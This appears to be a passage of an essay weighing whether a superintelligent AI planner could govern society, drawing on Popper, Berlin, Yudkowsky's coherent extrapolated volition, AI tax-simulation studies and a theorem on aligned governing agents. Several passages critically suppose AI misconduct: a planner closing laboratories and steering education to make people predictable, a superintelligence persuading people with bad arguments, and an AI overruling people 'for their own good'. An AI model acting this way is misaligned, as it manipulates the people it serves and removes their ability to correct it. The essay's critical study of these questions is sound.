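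Prices are also a better guide to small changes than to large ones. Lange pointed out that current prices reflect current conditions, whereas a big investment changes incomes, techniques and even wants. People did not demand television sets until there was a television industry. He took this as a reason to leave long-term investment to planners, but it is equally a reason to doubt that planners have the data. In a country without railways, a planner can use the price of a cart journey to estimate what one more cart would be worth, but that price is very little help in predicting where people will choose to live twenty years after the first line opens.

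## Whether prediction could replace trial and error

A planner that can't rely on prices to foresee the effects of a large change needs another way to learn them. Popper thought the only way was to make the change, see what went wrong and correct it. A superintelligence might instead make its mistakes in a simulation. Aircraft designers already test early designs in software, where a failure harms nobody, and a planner with a good enough model of society could test pension systems and constitutions the same way.

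However, a simulation can only work out the consequences of what its builders put into it. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani (2021) repeats an example from a talk by Hilary Greaves. Many teenage girls in poor rural areas miss school, and it seemed plausible that they stayed home during their periods and that free sanitary products would bring them back. At least one study found that the products made no difference to how long girls stayed in school. A simulation built on that theory would have predicted success. A superintelligence would start with better theories but would still need some evidence that they were true.

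### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper thought there was also a limit on prediction that no amount of evidence could remove. He set out the argument in the preface he wrote for the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
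3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that forecasts social development as physics forecasts eclipses.
5. Historicism aims at such forecasts, so it collapses.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains that Popper's main target was the Marxist belief that economic laws guarantee worsening crises and then socialism.

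Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since nuclear weapons and the contraceptive pill changed history. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper defends briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, the idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

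This is true, but it only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. People can often predict that chemists will find a cheaper battery without knowing how it will work, and a planner may need no more than that. Popper granted that the short defence was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results. That proof appeared in full in *The Open Universe* (1982).

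As a rough sketch of the idea, suppose we ask a machine at nine o'clock to predict what it will have worked out by noon. It must do the reasoning that would have taken it until noon, so it gets the answer too late for a prediction. If it finds a shortcut and finishes at ten, it has only reached its noon result early, and it still can't predict what it will work out in the remaining two hours.

Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if H predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if H predicted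 that it would stop. H would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers has derived the impossibility of self-prediction from this theorem.

Popper's own versions are more open to dispute. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) examines three arguments he published in 1950. Two of them amount to the claim that a physical machine can't hold a complete description of itself, which is a limit on its memory and measurements. The third relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that some mathematical questions can't be decided within a given system. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a predictor that answers such questions with an error message, and that this message would be easy to predict.

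Turing's argument shows only that no method of prediction works in every case. A machine can still predict a great deal about itself, for example that it will answer the next question within a second.

### Masrani and Daniel on laws and trends

Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermism, and Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on the EA Forum. Daniel's best example was climate policy. Between now and 2100 people will learn a lot about batteries, renewable energy and living in a warmer world. Popper's argument implies that none of this can be predicted, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore the climate. Popper allowed conditional predictions, which state that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and Daniel asked why those would not be enough for longtermists. He thought the risks from AI were harder to forecast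 than the climate, but only in degree, and that people have to work with probabilities in both cases.

Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws, while forecasts about AI rest on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but a trend can stop at any time. If a child is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two, it doesn't follow that he will be fifty feet tall at fifty. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller, wrongly predicted mass famine for the 1970s because it extrapolated population growth without accounting for technical and social progress.

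Masrani finds the same mistake in a revised paper by Greaves and MacAskill. The paper multiplies the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives per century. Its estimates range from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

The distinction between laws and trends is sound, but it doesn't separate the climate from AI as neatly as Masrani wants. Scientists can use physics to calculate how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide. Future emissions depend on inventions and elections, so climate scientists calculate the warming for several levels of emissions. These are conditional predictions, and Daniel is right that people can plan with them. Masrani is more convincing than Daniel about the very large numbers. Scientists have tested the physics in climate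 forecasts many times, but nobody has tested any part of the estimate for the Milky Way, and expressing it as a probability adds no evidence.

In 2021 Masrani gave "we will have AGI [artificial general intelligence] in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. The example is less convincing now, because the trends he distrusted have continued and far fewer people would call the prediction nonsense. A trend can last long enough to be worth planning for without being a law. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of runaway machine intelligence on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy.

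In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani (2023) later defended prediction against the podcaster Brett Hall, a stricter follower of Popper who had said that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani predicts that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent. He argues that if such yes-or-no predictions were always wrong, one could reverse them and always be right. He has no objection in principle to a forecast by the economist Javier Milei, now Argentina's president, that inflation might reach 150 or 450 per cent after currency controls ended, depending on how much money people still wanted to hold. The forecast specifies its conditions, so events can show it to be wrong.

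A simulation of a new policy also produces conditional predictions, such as that employment will fall by a certain amount if parliament adopts a certain tax. Popper's argument has little force against such a forecast for next year, but a forecast for fifty years ahead would have to include among its conditions whatever people discover in the meantime. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to long-term plans than to large-scale ones.

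### What a faster mind could foresee

Popper wrote in the preface that his proof also covers societies of interacting predictors, so no society can predict its own future knowledge. In each case, the predictor is trying to foresee itself or a group it belongs to. But a superintelligence watching humans from outside might already know what they were going to discover. A mathematics teacher can often predict which mistakes a class will make and roughly when the pupils will master long division. Similarly, an AI that had already found a new drug could estimate how long human chemists would need to find it.

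Strictly applied, the proof limits how well an AI can predict its own discoveries and those of other AIs as fast and capable as itself. It does not show that an AI would be unable to predict slower human societies.

This advantage shrinks once the AI starts to govern. Takács takes from Popper the point that a predictor that influences the system it is predicting must also predict its own behaviour. Suppose a planner sets the taxes and also invents most of the new medicines. The society's condition in thirty years will depend on what the planner discovers in ten, which it can't know yet. The planner could solve this problem by fixing its decisions now and ignoring everything it learned later, but then it would be rigidly following a blueprint.

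A good reply to this is that a planner might be confident that its later decisions would turn out well without knowing what they would be. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a grandmaster can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make. But the rules of chess define winning, while a forecast that a society will do well is only as good as the planner's objective. People also can't check the forecast by examining the steps, because the planner doesn't know them either.

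A planner could also make people easier to predict by stopping them from learning. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper observed that planners who can't collect all the knowledge in individual minds try to simplify their task by using education and propaganda to make people think alike. A superintelligence that closed the laboratories and fixed the school curriculum would make better forecasts because people would learn less that could change their behavior. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a planner is governing well, and a planner rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to discourage new ideas.

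Prediction is also limited by how precisely we can measure the present. In a review of *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith explains Popper's point that tiny differences at the start can lead to very large differences later, which mathematicians now study as chaos. If the error in a forecast doubles every week, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Greater intelligence doesn't change this arithmetic. The limit applies less to averages. We know that July will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather on a given day months ahead. Similarly, a planner might foresee the average income in twenty years and still not know whether a particular general would attempt a coup.

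### Forecasts that people can read

People can react to a forecast once they know about it. Takács imagines a superintelligent predictor that knows every law of physics and every detail of a box with a red and a blue lamp. One lamp will light at noon, and at 11:59 the predictor must press a button of the colour it expects. But a simple circuit in the box detects which button the predictor has pressed and lights the other lamp. In Rummens and Cuypers's notation, the prediction P must equal the action A for the prediction to be correct, but the circuit makes A equal to not-P, so no value of P satisfies both.

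More computing power doesn't help. Rummens and Cuypers consider a very fast predictor and a slow subject, where the predictor could succeed by waiting until the subject had no time left to react. They object that this is hardly a prediction, and that a fixed deadline, such as 11:59, rules out waiting that long. The predictor may know that pressing the blue button will light the red lamp, but it can't express this knowledge by pressing a button. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes that the paradox shows only something obvious, that nobody can predict an event while acting to disprove the prediction.

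The example also depends on the subject having only two options and being determined to defy the prediction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast of a quantity can be correct even though people react to it. Suppose a city forecasts that x thousand cars will use a bridge tomorrow, and the forecast deters some drivers, so that 30 − x/2 thousand cars come. A forecast of 30,000 would bring only 15,000 cars, but a forecast of 20,000 would bring 20,000 and so be correct. The forecaster needs to find a number that remains correct after people hear it, and one exists whenever the response varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

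A planner could therefore publish many of its forecasts without making them wrong. It would have to keep the others secret, which is hard for a government that acts on its forecasts. If it expects a riot in one district and sends police there, the residents will learn of the forecast when the police arrive.

### Tax rules learned in simulated economies

Researchers have begun to design policies in simulations, though on a very small scale. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), mostly at the software company Salesforce, built *The AI Economist*, a program that learns to set income tax. Its economy is a grid on which a few simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn as much as it can for its effort, while a simulated planner learns which tax rates give the highest score.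 In one version, the score is total income multiplied by a measure of equality between 0 and 1. An economy with an income of 100 and an equality of 0.5 scores 50, the same as one with an income of 62.5 and an equality of 0.8.

The learned tax scored 16 per cent higher than one based on economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. The simulated workers discovered on their own that they could pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income, and the planner learned to do well despite this. That is encouraging, because human planners often fail to anticipate such tricks. But the planner had learned only from simulated workers, and when an earlier version of the work, from 2020, also tested the learned tax on paid human players in a simplified game, it did only about as well as Saez's formula on the same score.

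Koster and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, involved people earlier in the process. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how to divide it among the players. The researchers first recorded how people played, then trained virtual players to play and vote as those people did. Then an AI searched for the rule that would win the most votes among the virtual players.

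New human players then tried the learned rule and its rivals, and a majority voted for it over an equal split and over a rule that paid people in proportion to their contributions. The learned rule based payments mainly on the share of their own money that players had contributed, which helped those who started with little, and it gave almost nothing back to players who kept most of theirs. The researchers presented the method as a way to find promising rules, not as a recipe for government by AI.

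Democratic AI transferred to real people better than the AI Economist's tax did, probably because its virtual players were trained on data from human players. The games were also short and had few possible moves, so the researchers could record people in nearly every situation that mattered. A planner who wants to redesign a whole society can't do this, because nobody has lived in the new society yet.

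### How well simulated people match real ones

Language models have since made it possible to simulate people in far more situations, because they are trained on so much of what people write. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer a long social survey as that person. The models matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the models were about 85 per cent as accurate as the participants at reproducing those answers.

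Later tests were less favorable. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) tested models that had each been given one person's answers to hundreds of questions. It compared these "twins" with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's. The weak correlation is compatible with the better earlier result, because a model can match many answers just by giving the most common one, without capturing how one person differs from another.

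A planner may need to predict only average effects, not what each individual will do. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the average effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, though it tended to overestimate their size. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than specialized psychological theories did.

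Simulations of whole economies have been tested less against reality. In *LLM Economist*, Karten and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate up to a hundred workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, and another model to propose tax rates. This method found rates that gave the simulated workers higher welfare than Saez's formula did, but no country has tried them, so we don't know whether real workers would respond in the same way.

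The language models in these studies are well behind today's, so a superintelligence would surely do better. A more lasting problem is that the successful tests measured how people respond to a small change while the rest of their lives stays the same. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that patterns in economic data may disappear when a government changes its policy, because people had formed their habits under the old one. A planner that understood why people behave as they do could allow for some of this. But it would need to try some of its measures on real people to check its understanding, preferably one at a time so that it could tell which part of its model was wrong. Even a good simulation would therefore depend on piecemeal engineering, though it could make that process much faster, with fewer failures.

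### A theorem about governing agents

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask how accurate a model of society would have to be for an AI to govern with a guarantee. They describe society as a series of states. In each state the AI takes an action, and society moves to a new state with some probability. Each person has a fixed level of satisfaction with every possible state, and a formula, such as the average, combines these levels into one measure of social welfare. Each period of delay multiplies welfare by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so later welfare counts for less.

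An agent is aligned, on their definition, if it always acts to make the expected total of this welfare as large as possible. It is "probably approximately aligned" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it comes within ε of the best possible total. The theorem says that an agent of this kind exists, and that a computer can work out its decisions, if the agent has a model p̂ of the true probabilities p such that, for every state and every action:

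D(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. In the proof, the agent simulates several possible results of each action, then several results of each action that might follow, and so on for a fixed number of steps. It asks a sample of citizens how satisfied they would be with the simulated states and picks the action with the best estimate. The sample can stay small even in a large country if welfare is average satisfaction, but if welfare is the satisfaction of the worst-off person, the agent has to ask nearly everyone, because a sample might miss that person.

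The condition on the model is very strict. If we accept a result within a tenth of the full range of welfare (ε = 0.1ΔW) and look about ten periods ahead (γ = 0.9), the divergence must stay below 0.000000125. When the model gives an event a probability of 50 per cent, the true probability must then be within about 0.025 percentage points of that. If we look about a hundred periods ahead (γ = 0.99), the margin shrinks to 0.00025 percentage points. The model must meet the same standard for actions that no government has taken, in states that no society has been in.

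The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so the theorem doesn't prove that an agent with a worse model must govern badly. We also can't use it to check whether a given AI meets the condition, because, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out, measuring the model's accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities. They doubt that anyone could use such an agent as the main tool for social decisions.

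They propose a weaker guarantee for any AI, including one whose reasoning nobody understands. A filter estimates the long-run value of each action the AI might take and blocks the action unless the estimate exceeds a minimum by a safety margin. This is meant to keep society out of states from which even the best later decisions could not bring welfare back to an acceptable level. The filter also works with an inaccurate model, but a worse model requires a wider margin, and with a poor enough model the filter blocks every action.

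Both guarantees assume that the population and its preferences never change. Berdoz and Wattenhofer admit that this is doubtful and say it isn't clear how to model changing preferences. Popper expected people's ideals to shift during any long reconstruction, and a government that could choose among all possible policies would influence what its citizens want. An agent could then meet the theorem's definition of alignment for the preferences people had at the start, while the people living under it wanted something else.

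## Whether the right goal can be found

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem takes a formula for social welfare as given. An agent that maximizes average satisfaction will govern differently from one that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off person. A perfect model of society could predict how the results would differ, but it could not determine which formula to use. Popper thought that science could never settle that choice, and that utopian planners would impose their own by force.

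### How disagreement about ideals leads to violence

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper observes that when people have to settle a disagreement, they can either argue about it or fight. His complaint against utopian politics is that it leads people to fight. The argument has four steps:

1. Science cannot choose between ultimate ends. Some people venerate violence, while Popper hates it, and no experiment could show who is right.
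2. People have different ideals of society. Argument can't always settle these differences, so they come to resemble differences of religion.
3. A utopian project needs the same aim for a long time, because planners who keep changing it may go round in circles.
4. Planners must therefore win over or crush their rivals, and stamp out even the memory of other ideals.

The second step needs more support, because people with different ideals can often live side by side, as a monastery and a commune can in the same valley. The blog essay *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* points out that conflict arises when nobody can realize one vision without eliminating another. This is likely when each vision covers the whole of society.

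The essay also objects that Popper stretches the word "violence" to include propaganda and the suppression of criticism. It cites Aldous Huxley's remark to George Orwell that the more insidious kind of regime would control people's minds so that they sincerely agreed with it. A superintelligence that could persuade anyone might not need police. Popper's answer to this doesn't depend on how we define violence. He held that reasonable people are ready to be convinced as well as to convince others, and he thought even gentle persuasion was dangerous if the persuaders were certain they had nothing to learn. A planner that nobody could persuade would fail this test, even if it could change everyone's mind without hurting anyone.

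The first step is limited, because Popper thinks people can still criticize ends rationally. He does this himself by pointing out an ideal's consequences. He argues that blueprints produce violence, and admits that this will persuade only people who hate violence. Many disagreements about ends are also partly about facts. Two people who disagree about long prison sentences may both want less crime, and differ only over whether long sentences reduce it. A superintelligence could settle such factual disputes, but nobody knows how much disagreement would remain.

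### Berlin on values that conflict

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, thought some conflicts would remain however much anyone knew. In a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, he described three assumptions he had found in most of the great moral and political thinkers: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Popper's objection to utopianism is mostly about the second assumption, so a planner with a better method might escape his objection. Berlin also rejected the third, and if he was right, a better method would only confirm that the answers conflict.

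Berlin took the idea from Machiavelli, who wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic. He thought such a state needed brave, proud and resourceful citizens, and that people who practised Christian humility would be trampled on. Machiavelli thought people had to choose between the two moralities because nobody could combine them, but he didn't condemn the Christian virtues. Later in the address, which he reprinted as *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin calls a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent".

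Isaiah Berlin denied that his value pluralism was relativism, which treats a difference in values like one person's preference for coffee and another's for champagne, with nothing more to say about it. He thought someone who lives by humility can understand why another person would devote a life to courage, and see that courage is a real good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* separates two of Berlin's claims about values. The first is that some values are incompatible, which Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, takes to mean that we can't maximize them all at once, although we can find compromises. The second is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for weighing them.

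An optimizer can deal with incompatible values if someone tells it how much each one counts. Suppose a society has ten points to divide between liberty, L, and equality, E, and a planner gives liberty a weight of w:

score = wL + (1 − w)E, where L + E = 10

The planner does best by putting all ten points into liberty if w is 0.51, and all ten into equality if w is 0.49. A formula that gave less credit for each additional point would lead to a mixture, but somebody would have to choose that formula too. A superintelligence could find out exactly how much equality is lost for each gain in liberty, but if the values are incommensurable, there are no correct weights for it to discover.

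Berlin defended his view partly by appealing to ordinary experience, but this evidence is weaker for a very rich future. He said that society sometimes has to limit liberty to feed the hungry. If food cost almost nothing, this conflict would mostly disappear. But wealth wouldn't help a judge who has to choose between punishing a crime as it deserves and showing mercy. A planner could end that conflict by changing people so that they no longer cared about mercy, but Berlin thought this would mean abandoning the value.

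Berlin's argument is an objection to giving an AI one final target and expecting that target to be uniquely correct. A planner who accepted it could still use AI to prevent famines, because a world can be much better than ours without being the best one. Berlin himself held that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, and he wanted compromises that would keep people from having to make desperate choices.

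### Whether a machine could discover moral truth

A defender of the AI-optimized future might reply that Popper and Berlin were wrong, and that there is one true morality that humans have been too limited to find. Many philosophers believe in moral truths, and a superintelligence might be better at finding them than we are.

An AI searching for the right goal would need a way to recognize it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on AI alignment, points out that engineers can't just tell a machine to compute what is right, but have to give it a question it can compute. If they have no idea what makes an answer right, they have no grounds for rejecting a machine that equates rightness with the number of paperclips.

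If a machine announced that it had found the moral truth, people would have trouble checking the claim. We can test a prediction by waiting to see what happens, and a computer can check a proof step by step. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and many moral disputes are about the premises. Brilliant scientific work would show that the machine was intelligent, but intelligent people who agree about physics still disagree about ethics.

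We could check the machine's conclusions against our own moral intuitions, but if they matched, we would learn little, and if they shocked us, we wouldn't know whether the machine had made a discovery or a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have horrified even most abolitionists. So our horror at a moral conclusion doesn't show whether it is right or wrong.

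The most hopeful possibility is that the machine could teach people. If it gave arguments that they could follow and criticize, they could come to accept its conclusions without taking them on trust. But a superintelligence skilled at persuasion could also make a bad argument look good. A machine that only taught would also be just an adviser, and people could still decide not to follow its advice.

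Even if everyone knew the machine was right, that would not entitle it to impose its conclusions. Popper traces utopianism to an attitude he finds in Plato's "rule of the wise", which is "claiming power on the basis of one's superior intellectual gifts". One of his objections is that people who know how little they know will not claim such power, but this would carry less weight against a mind that hardly ever made mistakes. Popper also demands that everyone have the right to arrange their own life, as far as this is compatible with the equal rights of others, and this demand would apply even to an infallible planner. He recalls the people who were burned alive with the genuinely kind intention of saving souls from hell. Someone who judges actions only by their results would have to say that these burnings were wrong only because the religious beliefs behind them were false.

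Being right sometimes justifies force. Governments that abolished slavery didn't wait for slaveholders to agree, and they were justified because slaveholders were doing terrible harm to other people. A machine that was right about a similar harm might have a good case for preventing it, but that wouldn't give it the right to arrange everyone's life. And if Berlin was right that there are several good ways to live, a machine that knew the moral truth would have no reason to make everyone live the same way.

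### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an alternative called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wants agree, instead of looking for moral truth. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box B would go against his decision but respect what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

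The AI would model the minds of everyone now alive and estimate what they would want under four conditions:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was;
- they thought faster, which Yudkowsky also takes to include thinking better;
- they were more like the people they wished they were, so that a man who hated his neighbour, but would be glad to lose his hatred, would not count as wanting the neighbour dead;
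- they had "grown up farther together", so that they had influenced one another and not developed alone.

The AI would then look for agreement, but a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would be more cautious if it couldn't predict what someone would want, if the person's wishes contradicted each other, or if the result would be very hard to explain to that person today.

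The AI would need stronger evidence to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't then fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

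Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a beginning. The AI would work out what people would want it to do next, and might replace itself with a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that some of his rules for weighing wishes might not belong in the starting program, because they could make it too hard to agree on better ones. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

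Yudkowsky chose this roundabout method because he thought any list of moral principles would be too short. Human beings have hundreds of drives, and if programmers gave a machine rough copies of ten, it would ignore the others. It might, for example, keep us safe by taking away our liberty. The programmers' principles might also be wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that allowed for moral growth, so that people could get beyond the mistakes of the machine's builders.

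He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over what the AI would do, which is Popper's problem. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists writing a superintelligence who are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew doing the same. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be no use. They could ask him to look beyond his present opinions and include the whole world, and then they would have to take the same advice. Arbital compares this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find it.

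This is an improvement on a blueprint. Popper argues that planners crush their rivals because each group already knows which society it wants. If the groups agreed on a procedure before anyone knew the result, they would have less to fight about. Arbital admits that such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer, or if the AI doesn't reveal its answer. Once people knew the answer, the losers might well change their minds about the procedure.

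### Whether extrapolated wants would agree

More knowledge might not make people's wishes agree. If Berlin's Roman and Christian both learned everything there is to know, each might become surer of his own way of life. Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory.

Arbital proposes that the AI act where people's wishes agree and leave them alone where they don't. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips, so it would do that, but it would let them choose their own pizza toppings. This works for pizza because one person's topping doesn't affect anyone else's. But an unnamed commenter on the page points out that many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and these compete for resources. If some people want distant planets left untouched and others want them full of cities, the AI can't satisfy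 both, and leaving the planets alone would favour the first group.

People's extrapolated wishes might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish at heart, they might let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the program, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and would also be imposing his own ends on humanity. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project veto the result. After a veto, the AI would try again and leave out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. This might prevent the worst outcomes, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

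Another objection is that choosing the procedure already means choosing ends, because someone has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The commenter lists possibilities including equal weight for everyone now alive, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, some weight for future generations, or weight in proportion to people's present influence.

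Arbital would include everyone alive today, even infants and remote tribes, because ignoring living people who have no power would be unfair. It leaves out animals partly because they can't get angry and withdraw their support from the project, though human wishes could still protect them. These reasons are understandable, but they are moral and political, and somebody who thinks animals matter as much as people will reject them.

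Technical choices can matter just as much. Arbital describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one method of combining people's wishes. Under this method, people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would genuinely like to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If we score heaven as 1, an empty future as 0 and hell as −100, and assume that all the other people would choose the same heaven, each of them can expect the following if bargaining fails:

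0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the other 99 per cent would be willing to give up almost everything to avoid a breakdown, and the cruel minority could demand nearly all the world's resources. Giving everyone an equal chance, which sounds fair, would here hand the future to the worst people. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and said that anyone who couldn't be relied on to notice such problems, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out his proposal.

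People may also object to the AI's account of what they want. Among humans, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's disagreement settles the matter once Fred has heard the argument. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protested, because humans are bad at such extrapolations and too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". An AI might not have these faults, but Fred would have no easy way of knowing that. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper complained of rulers who impose their "higher" values on others "in order, as it were to save their souls". An AI that overruled Fred because it thought a wiser Fred would agree would be doing something very similar.

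Coherent extrapolated volition is better than a fixed list of goals, because it at least allows that its designers may be mistaken. But it doesn't get around Popper's first step, since they still have to choose ends that science can't determine. It is also very difficult to carry out. Arbital says it would be far too hard for a first attempt and recommends that the first such AI perform a limited task instead.

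### Popper's rule about suffering

Popper tried to reduce the problem by arguing that governments should fight concrete evils and leave the pursuit of happiness to private effort. He thought that a suffering person makes a direct moral appeal for help, but that nobody has a similar duty to make a contented person happier. He also denied that pleasure and pain can be measured on a single scale where one cancels the other. In a passage quoted in NPTEL's *Economic and utilitarian theories*, he warned that the greatest happiness principle "can easily be made an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship".

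Popper's practical reason was that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals. The essay on his critique of utopianism questions this, because people rank evils differently and their rankings change. Bullying and sexual harassment, for instance, now get far more attention than they used to. The essay also suggests that every evil implies an ideal, its absence, and that enough of these absences would add up to something like a utopia. But it acknowledges that someone can want to end great pain without trying to bring about great pleasure, because there is a middle state with neither.

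A weaker form of Popper's claim still holds. People who agree that unemployment and inflation are both bad may disagree about which to deal with first, but the losing side can hope for its turn at the next election. People whose ideal society loses to a rival blueprint can't expect a turn, because the planners intend the new society to last.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), made the best-known objection to the kind of negative utilitarianism in which only reducing suffering matters. He imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. People who live out their natural lives will certainly suffer to some extent, so a ruler who wants only to minimize suffering has a duty to use the weapon.

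Suppose a million people each have 10 units of joy and 1 unit of pain in their lives. We can score their world by subtracting the total pain from the total joy, or by ignoring the joy and counting the pain as a negative.

| World | Joy minus pain | Pain only |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 9,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| With nine-tenths of the pain removed | 9,900,000 | −100,000 |
| With all the pain removed | 10,000,000 | 0 |
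| Empty | 0 | 0 |

If only pain counts, the empty world ranks above every world that contains any pain, however happy its people are. It ties with a happy world without pain, but the ruler can bring about the empty world at once and with certainty. Even if the killing caused each person half a unit of pain, the total would be −500,000, which is still better than letting everyone live. Smart makes the same point about a single murder, saying that the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually outweigh the brief misery of a stiletto in the back.

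Smart admitted that the example didn't quite work against Popper, because Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. But he thought these principles rested on the misery that intolerance and tyranny cause in the long run, and there would be no such misery if everyone were dead. Even if the principles were independent, he argued, someone who took reducing suffering seriously enough would override them.

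The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks that only suffering counts, but Popper probably didn't think that. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1989), wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* that charity should keep us from reading Popper this way. Giving priority to relieving misery makes more sense as a rule of thumb for public policy, which is how he describes it. Popper's own words support this reading. He called the fight against avoidable misery an aim of public policy and said that happiness should be left mainly to private initiative, which would be odd if he didn't mind whether anyone was left to pursue it. He was advising governments that make mistakes and are tempted to make people happy by force.

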